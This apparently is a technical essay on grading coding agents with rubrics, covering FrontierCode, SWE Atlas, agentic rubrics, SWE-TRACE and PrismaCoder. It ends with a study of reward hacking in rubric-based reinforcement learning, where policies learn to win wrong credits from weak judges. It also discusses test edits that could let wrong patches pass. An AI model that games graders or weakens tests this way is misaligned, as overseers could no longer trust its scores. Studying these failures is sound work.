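| Mechanical cleanliness | Runs a shell command in the same way | The build and the linter succeed |
| Test correctness | Runs the agent's own tests on the unfixed code, where they must fail | The new test fails while the bug is still there |
| Scope | Limits which files, how many lines and which parts of a file may change | Only the billing file and its tests change |
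| Code quality | Gives a model judge the patch and a written instruction | The patch uses `days_between` |

Hidden tests can reject a correct patch over a detail such as a function's name. For open-ended tasks, Cognition therefore built mutagent, a tool in which a language model edits the tests, or sometimes the application code, to fit the agent's implementation. If the hidden test calls `is_overdue` and the agent named its function `past_due`, the tool can change the call before running the test. Running the tests still determines the result, but that result now depends on the model changing only superficial details. An edit that also loosened the test's requirements would let a wrong patch pass.

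Running the agent's tests on the unfixed code catches tests that don't detect the bug, like the earlier one that checked only that the late fee was `not None`. The check is weaker when the task is to add a new function, because any test that calls the function will fail on code that doesn't have it yet. A test that can never pass would also satisfy the check, unless the agent's tests are run on the finished patch too. SWE Atlas, Scale AI's benchmark, does this for its test-writing tasks. Raghavendra and colleagues require the agent's tests to pass on working code and fail when the relevant code is replaced with a stub that does nothing.

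The scope check is mostly deterministic. It can forbid changes to specific files, require that others be deleted, and cap the number of changed lines or files. It needs a model only for finer limits, such as keeping a change inside one function.

Only the code-quality check depends entirely on a model's judgement, and the maintainer can narrow what the model has to judge. For example, the criterion can name `days_between` so that the judge doesn't have to search other files for it.

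### Blockers and the score

Each criterion is either a *blocker*, which a maintainer would treat as a hard stop in review, or a non-blocker, such as readability or type safety. Blockers include tests of correctness but can also cover performance or scope. A patch that fails any blocker scores 0. A patch that meets them all passes, and its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets. An invented rubric for the late-fee bug might look like this:

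| Criterion | Type | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The hidden tests pass | Blocker | 3 |
| The existing tests and the build pass | Blocker | 2 |
| Only the billing file and its tests change | Blocker | 2 |
| The patch uses `days_between` | Non-blocker | 2 |
| The new test has a clear name | Non-blocker | 1 |

A patch that meets every criterion except the reuse of `days_between` scores 0.8, but one that breaks only the scope limit scores 0, the same as an empty patch. If five attempts score 1.0, 0.8, 0.7, 0 and 0, the pass rate is 60% and the average score is 50%.

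This prevents the kind of compensation seen in the sodium bicarbonate example. It also makes the score depend mainly on the blockers. Cognition reports that Claude Sonnet 5 had a pass rate of 57.6% and a score of 53.8% on the full set of tasks. If both figures come from the same runs, its passing patches earned about 93% of the available weight on average.

That 93% doesn't necessarily mean the patches were well written, because every passing patch gets the full weight of the blockers. Sonnet 5's passing patches would have missed about 13% of the non-blocker weight if non-blockers made up half the total weight, and about a third of it if they made up a fifth.

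Latent Space's *[AINews] FrontierCode* (2026), a newsletter involved in the project, describes benchmarks like this one as turning into feedback for reinforcement learning. FrontierCode's score would be a gated reward like those described earlier, but with more conditions to meet, so more groups of rollouts would give no update. For example, eight rollouts could each fail a different blocker, and the group would give no update because all eight would score 0.

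### Two patches with the same output

Lu and colleagues publish one task in detail, from a C++ project called jsonschema that prints warnings from many places in its code. The agent must write a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that adds the prefix `warning:` and returns an output stream for the rest of the message. Warnings must always go to standard error, the channel programs use to report problems, and the agent must use the new function for every warning.

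Some warnings span several lines, and one blocker requires the whole message to go through the new function. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through it and wrote the rest directly to `std::cerr`, the standard error stream. The messages below are simplified.

```cpp
// meets the blocker
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes schema identifiers.\n"
              << "Few projects need to do so.\n";

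// the approach Claude Opus 4.8 took
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes schema identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Few projects need to do so.\n";
```

Both versions print the same text in the same place, so a test of the program's output cannot tell them apart. The difference appears only if somebody changes the function later. Suppose the project decides to keep its warnings in a file:

```cpp
auto LOG_WARNING() -> std::ostream & {
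  return warning_file << "warning: ";
}
```

The first version moves the whole message to the file, while the second moves only the first line and leaves the rest on the user's screen. Every multi-line warning in the codebase is written as if `LOG_WARNING()` and `std::cerr` were the same stream, so a maintainer would have to find and correct each one, even though the new function was meant to put the decision about where warnings go in one place.

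A test could detect the problem by temporarily redirecting `LOG_WARNING()` and checking that nothing still reaches `std::cerr`. But someone would have to anticipate the mistake to write that test, and once they've anticipated it, writing a rubric criterion is simpler.

Whether the fault should be a blocker is less clear. The task required the agent to use the function for every warning, and the later lines are part of the warning. But the style instructions in the prompt only specified which version of the code to start from, and a maintainer could ask for the correction in a single review comment. A blocker gives an otherwise excellent patch a score of 0. That is reasonable for a benchmark that measures whether the patch is ready to merge as it stands, but less reasonable for training if the model makes the same mistake in every rollout.

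### Testing the rubric

Lu and colleagues explain why a rubric is harder to check than a set of tests. Tests sort patches into correct and incorrect, so their author can check the verdict on each patch separately. A rubric also has to rank the correct patches, so its author must compare several of them and check that the better ones score higher.

Each task's author first goes through the rubric and records the reason for every criterion. The author then acts as a lazy or dishonest programmer, much as in Cognition's reward hardening, and tries to pass with a wrong or incomplete solution. If it passes, the rubric needs another criterion or a better test. The author also writes a valid solution that differs from the reference, such as one that moves the due-date rule into the invoice class. If that solution fails, the rubric is too rigid. Cognition's agent Devin looks for further ways to cheat.

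Next, the author writes four solutions meant to get different scores between 0 and 100%. This calibration can reveal badly chosen weights. In the invented rubric above, the blockers carry 70% of the weight, so no patch can score between 0 and 70%. An author trying to separate a barely acceptable patch from a good one would have to shift weight to the non-blockers.

An experienced contributor then reviews the task, followed by a Cognition researcher. Researchers also solve a random subset of the tasks themselves to check whether the instructions are clear and the grading is fair. Most tasks go back for revision more than once.

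These rubrics probably get more scrutiny than most training rubrics, but much of it depends on one person's imagination and standards. The same person writes both the criteria and the four calibration solutions, so a good spread of scores shows only that the rubric matches that person's opinion. Lu and colleagues don't report testing whether a second maintainer of the same project would rank the four solutions in the same order.

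The process also set higher standards than the projects had applied. According to Cognition, the reference solution in 60% of the original tasks differed from the code the project had merged, and reviewers often found subtle errors in the merged version. Some of those merged patches might therefore fail the rubric. Similarly, METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their projects had accepted. FrontierCode's "mergeable" is probably closer to what maintainers want with 40 hours to think about a task than to what they ordinarily accept.

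### Scores by version

Lu and colleagues sort the 150 tasks by difficulty into three overlapping sets. They run each model five times at every effort setting and report the setting with the best average. In the first version, published on 8 June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led on all three sets, and Kimi K2.6 was the best open model.

| | Diamond (hardest 50) | Main (hardest 100) | Extended (all 150) |
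|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13.4% | 34.3% | 51.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 3.8% | 16% | 37% |

Each set contains the one before it, so we can estimate the scores on the easier tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 scored about 55% on the middle 50 tasks and 87% on the easiest 50. Kimi K2.6 scored about 79% on the easiest 50. The widely quoted 13.4% is a score on only the hardest third. If Cognition chose those tasks by how badly models did on them, a low score was guaranteed. GPT-5.5 came second on Diamond with 6.3%, but it used as little as a quarter of the tokens.

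Version 1.1 changed the scoring to distinguish ordinary internet use from looking up the solution, and runs flagged for the latter get 0, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. The projects are public, so an agent may be able to find the merged fix online. In Cognition's table of September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led on Main with 53.3%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 50.9% and Cognition's own SWE-2 with 50.0%. Part of the rise from June's 34.3% could come from the change of version.

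Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 on 27 October 2026. The table shows six of the eight models it compared.

| Model | Version 1.1 Main | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% |

Cognition's newer SWE-2.1 came close to GPT-6 Astra's score on version 2.0.

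Version 2.0 has 43% more blockers than version 1.1, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines. It also puts more weight on what Cognition calls *thoroughness*, which means meeting requirements that the prompt doesn't state but a careful programmer would infer. For example, the prompt might describe a wrong fee on the billing program's invoices when monthly statements have the same error, and an agent might correct only the invoices. Leaving the error in the statements is a fault in behaviour, so a low score on version 2.0 is weaker evidence of poor style than it might appear.

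### What outsiders can check

Cognition sells SWE-2 through Devin and advertised it partly on its FrontierCode score, which was within a point of Claude Fable 5.1's at 64% lower cost. Cognition also says it has applied FrontierCode's principles in training its models. It could therefore end up with a model that suits its own benchmark better than it suits users.

The published scores give limited support to this worry. SWE-2 came third of eight models on version 1.1 but sixth on version 2.0. However, Kimi K3, the model Cognition trained SWE-2 from, lost about as many points. SWE-2 led Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on version 1.1 and 6.2 on version 2.0, so the benefit of Cognition's training carried over to the harder version. Both versions reflect Cognition's idea of good engineering, though, so the comparison can't show whether other maintainers would see the same improvement.

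Cognition keeps the tasks private so that developers can't train models on them, but this also prevents outsiders from reading most of the criteria or reproducing the scores. Cognition says it will evaluate models for any company that develops them. Epoch AI lists the benchmark's results on its site, but it takes them from Cognition's leaderboard.

Cognition's claim about the accuracy of its grading is also hard to interpret, because the announcement states it in two ways. In the introduction, Lu and colleagues say that FrontierCode has an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro. Later they say that it produces 81% fewer *misclassifications* than other leading benchmarks, which would also include good patches that the checks reject. The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026), an outside summary, repeats only the first claim.

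The two claims could imply very different numbers of errors. If another benchmark wrongly accepted 20 patches and wrongly rejected 20, cutting false positives by 81% would leave about 4, but a stricter rubric might wrongly reject 30, for a total of 34 errors. Cutting all errors by 81% would leave about 8. Lu and colleagues do not explain who decided which verdicts were wrong. SWE-Bench Pro is also a weak baseline because many of its tasks are broken.

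### Expert rubrics for refactoring

SWE Atlas is more open, as Scale AI has released its tasks, grading software and judge prompts. Professional engineers wrote its rubrics, but they did not have to be maintainers of the projects. Its 70 refactoring tasks are a useful comparison because tests reveal little about the quality of a refactor.

Raghavendra and colleagues sort the refactoring criteria into four types. The table gives the range of pass rates across eight models using the same simple agent software.

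| Type of criterion | What it checks | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code maintainability | The agent removed the duplication or moved the code as asked | 41–70% |
| Artifact cleanup | Old definitions, helpers and unused imports are gone | 53–75% |
| Negative rubrics | The patch avoids breaking changes and other bad practices | 89–94% |
| Documentation | Comments and documents match the new structure | 39–80% |

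A patch fails if it misses any criterion of the first three types. Documentation is reported but does not affect the result. Unlike FrontierCode, SWE Atlas gives no extra credit for quality above the minimum.

Each model passed the tests on 60% to 80% of the refactoring tasks, but the share on which it met all the mandatory criteria was about 15 to 40 percentage points lower. Models rarely did anything the engineers had listed as bad practice. More often, they left the refactor incomplete, for example by creating the new shared function without deleting the old copies. The program still works, but the maintainers have more code to look after than before.

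A rubric that only listed bad habits would have missed most of this. The criteria that named the particular code to move or delete clearly separated the strongest model from the weakest, while the negative criteria barely did.

### Whether taste can be itemised

Both benchmarks assume that an expert's taste can be divided into separate criteria. A reviewer might object that people judge a patch as a whole, and that the seriousness of a fault depends on its context. For example, a maintainer might tolerate three copied lines in an urgent fix but reject them in a refactor meant to remove duplication. Taste also varies between projects, so no general list of criteria will suit them all.

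Writing criteria for a single repository or task largely addresses the point about local taste. The `LOG_WARNING()` criterion would make no sense in another project, but it only has to apply to this one. Writing criteria for a single task also helps with the first point, because the maintainer knows whether the task is an urgent fix or a refactor and can decide whether duplication should block the patch.

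SWE Atlas provides some evidence that written criteria can capture local taste. Its test-writing rubrics separate conventions that apply across a whole repository, such as the testing framework, from those specific to one part of it, such as which helper functions to reuse. The eight models met 78% to 85% of the repository-wide criteria but only 58% to 69% of the local ones. The rubrics could show this difference only because experts had put more than general good practice into words.

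The reply is weaker when a patch takes an approach that the maintainer didn't expect. A criterion requiring `days_between` makes sense only if the patch counts days in the billing file. A better design might not need to count them there, and would lose the points. Trying the rubric on one alternative solution helps only with alternatives that the rubric's author can think of. A patch can also meet every criterion and still be awkward in a way that none of them covers.

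One option is to keep the list of criteria and add a judgement of the whole patch. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* describes Senior SWE-Bench, which uses real pull requests from 12 open-source projects. Its grading combines a rubric with checks for bloat, good practice and "relative taste", a term that suggests comparing patches with one another. Such a comparison could catch an awkward patch that meets every criterion, but it would bring back the kind of broad question that model judges answered poorly in Mittal and colleagues' study.

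The expert time required is a more immediate limit on using rubrics like these in training. At 40 hours each, FrontierCode's 150 tasks took at least 6,000 hours of expert work. The pool of 4,518 training tasks that Liufu and colleagues used would need about 180,000 hours, or 90 years of full-time work for one person. Maintainers could save some of that time by reusing a project's general conventions across its tasks, but the most informative criteria in both benchmarks name particular functions and files, so someone has to work them out for each task.

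## Rubrics written by models that have read the repository

Each FrontierCode task took experts over 40 hours to build, but a model can write a rubric for an existing task for about 25 cents. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, Scale AI, January 2026) describes a method in which an agent explores the repository and writes a checklist, and a judge then scores patches against the checklist without running them. At that price, rubrics for the 4,518 training tasks that Liufu and colleagues drew on would cost about $1,100.

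### How the agent writes a rubric

The agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, receives the issue and a copy of the repository. It has 30 turns to search and read the code, and is instructed not to attempt a fix. It writes criteria in four groups and gives each a weight of 1 (nice to have), 2 (important) or 3 (must have). The examples in the table are invented.

| Group | What it covers | Late-fee example | Weight |
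|---|---|---|---|
| File change | The edits are small, local and sufficient | Changes only the overdue check in `billing.py` | 2 |
| Spec alignment | The patch does what the issue asks | Charges no fee on the due date | 3 |
| Integrity | No weakened tests, mass renames or needless dependencies | Leaves the tests in `test_billing.py` intact | 2 |
| Runtime | The code should behave properly when it runs | Still accepts an invoice with no due date | 1 |

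The judge, GPT-5, receives the issue, the patch and the rubric, but not the repository, so each criterion must include any facts about the codebase that the judge needs, such as the existence of `days_between` in `dates.py`.

The score comes from explicit aggregation with no blockers, so a patch that still charges the fee on the due date would lose only 3 of the 8 points in the table. Judging costs about $0.003 per patch, or $0.38 for a training step with 128 patches. This is far below the earlier estimates, partly because the judge's input is so short.

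The agent's instructions tell it to learn the project's coding style, but none of the four groups is about readability or design. Of the six parts of taste, only limited scope has a group of its own.

### Choosing the best of 16 patches

Raghavendra and colleagues tested the rubrics by using them to choose among finished patches. Two open models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, each attempted all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified 16 times. For each problem, the patch with the highest rubric score became the model's answer, which counted as correct if it passed the benchmark's tests.

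| Method of choosing | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Most similar to the other attempts | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| Tests written by an agent | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to an agent's own fix | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| Judge's overall score, no rubric | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Agentic rubric | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

Choosing patches with the rubric gained more than half of what a perfect choice would have gained over a random one. GPT-5 also gave the overall scores in the fifth row, so the rubric accounts for the lead of 3.5 to 4 points over that row. The 54.2% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, but all the methods chose from the same patches, so the comparison between them is more precise than that error implies.

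This experiment involved no training, and the models that wrote the patches never received a rubric score, so they had no opportunity to learn what the judge would accept. Raghavendra and colleagues leave training to future work and list reward hacking among the problems it would raise. The experiment also cannot show whether the rubrics improved style, because it counts a tidier patch as a better choice only if the patch passes the tests.

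The quality of the rubric mattered more than the quality of the judge. Replacing GPT-5 with the smaller GPT-5-mini as the judge reduced the result for Qwen3-Coder from 54.2% to 52.6%. But when Qwen3-32B wrote the rubrics instead of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the result fell to about 43%, which is worse than GPT-5 did with no rubric. Part of the drop occurred because Qwen3-32B produced a valid rubric for only 74.6% of the problems. Its criteria were also harder to judge consistently. When GPT-5 scored the same criteria five times, its verdict changed on 9% of those written by Qwen3-32B and 2% of those written by Claude Sonnet 4.5.

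### What reading the repository adds

Raghavendra and colleagues measured the value of exploring the code by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 write rubrics from the issue alone. Results fell by 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B and 1.4 points for Qwen3-Coder.

Criteria written for a problem in a mathematics library show why. The model without repository access wrote a criterion requiring a patch that "targets code paths handling relational operators". The model with access wrote one requiring the patch to add a `visit_Compare` method to the class `EvaluateFalseTransformer`. A judge can check the second criterion by looking for the method, but to check the first it has to work out which code paths handle those operators.

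For Qwen3-32B, the 4.0-point loss is larger than the rubric's lead over a judge with no rubric. For Qwen3-Coder, the loss is only about a third of the lead, so most of the benefit came from dividing the judgement into parts. The experiment probably understates the value of reading the repository for code quality, because duplication and local conventions often don't affect the tests.

### Agreement with tests and with human patches

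Rubric scores predicted the test results fairly well, with a ROC-AUC of 0.886. This means a randomly chosen passing patch has a higher rubric score than a randomly chosen failing patch 88.6% of the time, compared with 50% if the scores were random. Most passing patches scored between 0.85 and 1.0, while failing patches often scored around 0.4 to 0.5.

This figure appears to pool patches from all the problems, which would make it overstate how useful the rubrics are for training. A rubric can score the many passing patches on an easy problem above the many failing ones on a hard problem without correctly ranking the attempts at either, but training with GRPO depends only on the ranking within each problem.

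The human patches that the projects had merged scored 0.82 on average. They lost points mainly on file change, where the rubrics were sometimes too strict about where the edit should go. Raghavendra and colleagues consider the rubrics broadly compatible with good human fixes. But this strictness suggests that the agent partly describes the patch it would have written. A model trained on such a rubric could learn to write that patch instead of the one a maintainer would prefer.

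### Flaws in patches that pass the tests

Some patches passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric. GPT-5 reviewed the criteria that these patches failed on a sample of 100 problems, and considered 54% of them useful objections. According to Scale AI's summary of the research, *Agentic Rubrics* (2026), the most common useful objections were that the patch missed the root cause (17.5%) or ignored important edge cases (15.1%). GPT-5 considered the other 46% unhelpful, often because they demanded one particular fix or repeated another criterion. No human checked these labels, and GPT-5 had also scored the patches against the rubric.

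In one example from the plotting library Matplotlib, saving a figure with a small inset chart crashed because a drawing object was missing. Qwen3-32B's patch returned a box of zero size when the object was missing. This stopped the crash and the tests passed, but the layout code now ignored the inset, so the saved figure could come out wrong. The rubric required the inset to keep its position and size, so the patch lost points.

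The same rubric also shows how generated criteria go wrong. Three of them are slightly different wordings of one requirement, that the patch set `self.figure` before a particular function call. The rubric therefore counts one decision three times and penalizes a correct patch that gets the missing object in another way.

Most of the useful objections concern behaviour, which better tests could also check. In GPT-5's list of possible labels, "style nit" was among the unhelpful ones. The analysis is therefore good evidence that generated rubrics can fill gaps in tests, but weak evidence that they capture taste.

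### One score without a rubric

SWE-RM, the reward model that improved coding results by 3 points when used in training, reads a complete attempt and predicts whether it resolves the issue, without using explicit criteria. This avoids writing a rubric for each task, but developers have no criteria to inspect or correct when the score is wrong.

*Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on newer and stronger models. Each method chose one of eight attempts at every problem in SWE-bench Verified. The last column gives the share of problems on which attempts tied for the highest score, for Nemotron and Qwen respectively.

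| Method of choosing | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Qwen 3.6 27B | Ties for first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 58.6% | 64.5% | – |
| SWE-RM | 61.6% | 67.6% | 18% / 18% |
| Agentic rubric | 62.8% | 65.6% | 57% / 89% |
| Rubric written after reading the attempts | 63.4% | 69.4% | 57% / 31% |
| Perfect choice | 76.2% | 78.6% | – |

Neither approach was clearly better, and the agentic rubric gained much less than it had in Scale AI's experiment. On Qwen 3.6 27B, it was only 1.1 points better than a random choice. One reason may be that Nemotron and Qwen wrote and judged the rubrics in this experiment, instead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The ties suggest another reason, which is that an agent that writes criteria before reading any attempts may list requirements that every competent attempt meets.

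Ties are a problem for training too, because attempts with equal scores get equal advantages. Writing the criteria after comparing the attempts reduced ties for Qwen but not for Nemotron.

A score can also be good at selecting patches but unsuitable for training. *SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites an argument from the SWE-RM research that a training reward must reliably separate good attempts from bad ones and have well-calibrated scores. Selection only requires ranking a good patch first, but in training every score in the group affects the update, including those of lower-ranked attempts.

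### SWE-TRACE rewards the process

Han and colleagues, from the phone maker vivo, use generated rubrics as a training reward. They object that a reward based only on tests gives two successful attempts the same score, even if the model found the fault directly in one and reread the same files and ran the same tests many times in the other.

Their rubric for each issue can cover four things:

- which files, classes or functions the agent should find
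- what kind of change it should make
- whether it works in a sensible order, without repeating checks that achieve nothing
- whether it stays within a reasonable number of steps.

MiniMax 2.5, a large open model, wrote the first rubrics, and Han and colleagues trained a smaller model to produce more like them. They then trained a scorer on pairs of attempts. In some pairs only one attempt passed the tests, and in others MiniMax 2.5 preferred the process of one. The training loss for each pair is

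*loss = −log σ(score of the better attempt − score of the worse attempt)*

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the better attempt scores much higher. Han and colleagues call the scorer a process reward model, a term that usually means a model that scores each step. In training, theirs gives one score, *s*, to the whole attempt after it ends.

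The reward combines *s* with the test result:

- if the patch fails its tests, *R = (1 − γ)s*
- if it passes, *R = γ + (1 − γ)s*

Here γ (gamma) is between 0.5 and 1. With γ = 0.8, failing attempts earn from 0 to 0.2 and passing ones from 0.8 to 1, so a failing attempt always earns less than a passing one, however well it was conducted. Dividing both lines by γ gives the additive reward *T + λq* from earlier, with λ = (1 − γ) ÷ γ, so γ = 0.8 corresponds to λ = 0.25.

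The model therefore still learns from the process score when every attempt in a group fails. The score's small weight makes no difference in such groups because Han and colleagues divide by the standard deviation.

This would be acceptable if a good process strongly predicted a good patch, but finding the right files is a weak predictor. Yao and colleagues measured the fraction of the correct patch's files that an agent had opened or edited, and used it to predict whether the attempt would succeed. The ROC-AUC never rose above 0.608, not much better than guessing, because agents often found the right files and then wrote the wrong fix. Criteria about the kind of change might predict success better.

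Han and colleagues trained models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters. They report that the smaller one substantially outperformed earlier open agents of its size on SWE-bench Verified, and that the larger one was among the leading open agents. These comparisons cover their whole method, which also includes 60,000 curated training problems and a search procedure that uses the scorer to choose each action, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the rubric reward.

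### PrismaCoder scores the code and the picture

Some programs produce visual output, such as a chart or a web page. Tests are a poor fit for these, because a program can run without errors and still draw an unreadable chart. *PrismaCoder* (Sun, Gong and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses two rubrics for each task, one for the code and one for the rendered image. Gemini 3 Pro writes the rubrics after reading an instruction but no repository, because the tasks are self-contained.

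Each rubric combines criteria shared by all tasks of the same type with criteria written for the particular instruction, and harder tasks get more of them. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, scores each criterion between 0 and 1. The weighted averages for the code and the image then form a single reward:

*R = λ_c × code score + λ_v × visual score*

The two weights add up to 1. A program that fails to run or render gets 0, so rendering acts as a gate.

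In one example, a model had to reproduce a web page. Its code contained the right text, colours and layout, and met all five code criteria. But the footer covered part of the page and cut off a button, and the image met only one of the five visual criteria, scoring 0.18. A judge that gave a single overall score rated the page 78 out of 100. Weighting the code and visual scores equally would give a reward of 0.59. This reflects the fault better than 78 does, but the perfect code score still hides much of it.

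Sun and colleagues first used the rubrics to select examples for ordinary supervised training. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on two sets of equal size, one chosen by rubric and one by a judge's overall score. The rubric set gave better results on every benchmark. The gain reached 24 points for the charting language Vega-Lite but was only a fraction of a point on Design2Code, which tests reproducing web pages from screenshots.

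They then used the same rubrics as rewards in reinforcement learning. To choose the tasks, they sampled five attempts at each of 20,000 candidates per domain and kept the 5,000 whose rubric scores varied most. This avoids groups in which every attempt scores the same, though it may also favour tasks that the judge scores inconsistently.

With two other base models, adding reinforcement learning to supervised training improved results on all twelve measures. Most of the gain on web pages came from reinforcement learning, while most of the gain on one chart benchmark came from supervised training. The full method raised the 9-billion-parameter model's average score on a benchmark of eight visualization languages from 41.2 to 54.0.

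This is the most direct evidence so far that training on generated rubrics can improve a model, but the improvement is mainly in what the programs draw. The code rubric checks properties of the source, and we can't tell from a better chart whether a maintainer would want to edit the program that drew it.

### A method that excludes pure style

Yao and colleagues (September 2026) also train on generated rubrics but deliberately leave out most style criteria. Their method, Contextual Early Reward, predicts whether an unfinished attempt will pass its tests. During training, it stops each attempt after 40 turns and uses the rubric score as the reward, without running the tests.

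GPT-5.6 Sol wrote up to six criteria for each task by comparing earlier attempts whose test results it was given. A search then adjusted the criteria's weights so that the rubric ranked those attempts as the tests did. This raised the rubric's agreement with the tests from 66.4% to 72.9% on pairs of attempts not used in the search. The reward therefore still depended on test results, even though training no longer ran the tests.

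A Qwen 3.5 9B model solved 44.5% of test problems before this training and 49.7% after training on complete attempts with test rewards. Training with the rubric reward instead raised the score to 51.6% and used about half as many tokens. The margins of error are about one point and do not include variation between training runs, so the token saving is more convincing than the 1.9-point gain over test rewards. Training discarded groups in which every attempt had the same reward, and this removed 34.3% of groups with test rewards but 9.9% with the rubric, which is one likely reason for the saving.

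The instructions for writing rubrics used to choose between attempts contain the rule on style: "Do not create standalone style rubrics for DRYness, helper extraction, formatting, comments, or cleanup." DRY ("don't repeat yourself") is the principle of avoiding duplicated code. The writer may include such details only if the patch shows a concrete risk to behaviour, compatibility or maintainability that affects the outcome of the task.

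The instructions for writing training rubrics omit this rule but call for criteria that help rank attempts by their final results. A weight search based on test results would also tend to remove a style criterion unrelated to those results. In an analysis of 1,891 generated criteria, code quality and maintainability received 0.47% of the total weight, and keeping the patch small received 5.47%.

### Should a rubric reward style directly?

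Yao and colleagues do not test the rule separately or argue for it at length, but it suits their goal. Suppose eight attempts contain the same fix and differ only in their comments. A criterion about comments would rank them even though they all get the same test result, and training would reinforce a difference unrelated to success. Criteria about style can also be hard to judge consistently. The study of program explanations found this for brevity.

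A maintainer who writes a criterion about comments knows what the project wants, but a model may fall back on its own habits, and the rubric would then reward the model's style instead of the project's. In Scale AI's experiment, some merged human patches lost points, which suggests that this already happens with the location of edits, even though location is easier to settle than taste.

However, these reasons for leaving style out of a prediction of test results do not show that a coding model should be trained without a style reward. METR's maintainers rejected working patches for poor quality, and a reward designed to match the tests would miss the same faults as the tests. Yao and colleagues measured success only on SWE-bench Verified's tests, so their results cannot show whether leaving out style made the code harder to maintain.

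The exception for concrete risks covers some of these faults, but its condition about the task's outcome could exclude others. Copying `days_between` into the billing file creates a real maintenance risk, but it doesn't affect whether the patch fixes the late-fee bug. The same is true of the multi-line warnings in FrontierCode's `LOG_WARNING()` task, so a strict reading of the rule would exclude a criterion that a maintainer made a blocker.

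The rule would suit refactoring tasks like those in SWE Atlas even less, because their whole purpose may be to extract a shared helper and clean up afterwards.

A sensible compromise is to keep requiring a concrete consequence but drop the condition that it affect the current task. The table applies this to the billing program.

| Criterion about style alone | Criterion with a consequence |
|---|---|
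| Avoids duplicated code | Uses `days_between`, so a change to date handling needs only one edit |
| Cleans up after the change | Deletes the old overdue check, which nothing calls any more |
| Has helpful comments | Explains why there is no fee on the due date, so nobody "corrects" the rule later |

The criteria on the right are easier to judge, and they give reasons that a maintainer can disagree with. The agent usually has to read the repository to write them, because it needs to know that `days_between` exists and that nothing else calls the old check.

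This approach would still miss some of what reviewers care about. A function can be awkward to read without any single consequence that an agent could name in advance. A developer could cover such qualities with a broader, gated criterion that has a small weight, but the judge's preferences would then influence which working patches training encourages.

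## Experiments in which the model learns to satisfy the rubric

Training on a rubric can teach a model to score well without getting better at the task. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by training models to answer medical and scientific questions, not to write code. They distinguished two reasons why a rising rubric score can be misleading. In *judge error*, the judge credits a criterion that the answer doesn't meet. In a *rubric gap*, the judging is correct but the criteria leave out something that matters.

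### Four training runs

Mahmoud and colleagues, at Scale AI, trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical and 19,806 scientific questions, each with its own rubric. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and the reward was the usual weighted sum of the judge's verdicts.

In each of the two domains, they trained the model once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B), keeping the other settings the same. A panel of more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the answers against the same rubrics. The panel's verdicts had no effect on training, so any difference between its scores and the training reward comes from the judging.

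### How judge error grew

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had just started to credit. They calculated how many of these new credits were wrong:

*exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel judges reject ÷ weight of all new credits*

If the judge credits 40 equally weighted criteria that it had not credited 25 steps earlier, and all three panel judges reject 20 of them, the rate is 50%. A credit counts as an error only if all three panel judges reject it, so the rate is a conservative estimate.

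| Run | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, weak judge | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak judge | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medical, strong judge | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, strong judge | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria, but this overstates its reliability for training because it includes many criteria that an answer plainly fails. Training reinforces the answers that win extra credit, and by the end about two-thirds of the new credits were wrong.

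Training with the weak judge still improved the medical model. The panel's score for it rose from 0.25 before training to 0.38 after 250 steps, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the training reward kept rising. This plateau may explain part of the increase in the exploitation rate. Once real improvements become rare, errors make up a larger share of the new credits, even if the judge is no less accurate.

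The decline also appeared on HealthBench, which uses physician-written rubrics and was scored by a different judge, GPT-4.1. The score of the model trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and stayed near that score. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, had the same problem. Their exploitation rate under the weak judge also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

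The rates for the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, are harder to interpret because some of its apparent errors may be the panel's. On a separate set of answers graded by human experts, it agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did. GPT-4o-mini did worse than the panel on the same test, by roughly 3 to 7 points out of 100.

### The criteria that judges get wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to diagnose 53,447 wrong credits, and a smaller model sorted them into three main types. The examples below are invented and use the earlier question about sodium bicarbonate.

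| What the judge did | Share of errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted part of a criterion that had several requirements | 36.0% | The criterion asks for a dose and a duration, and the answer gives only the dose |
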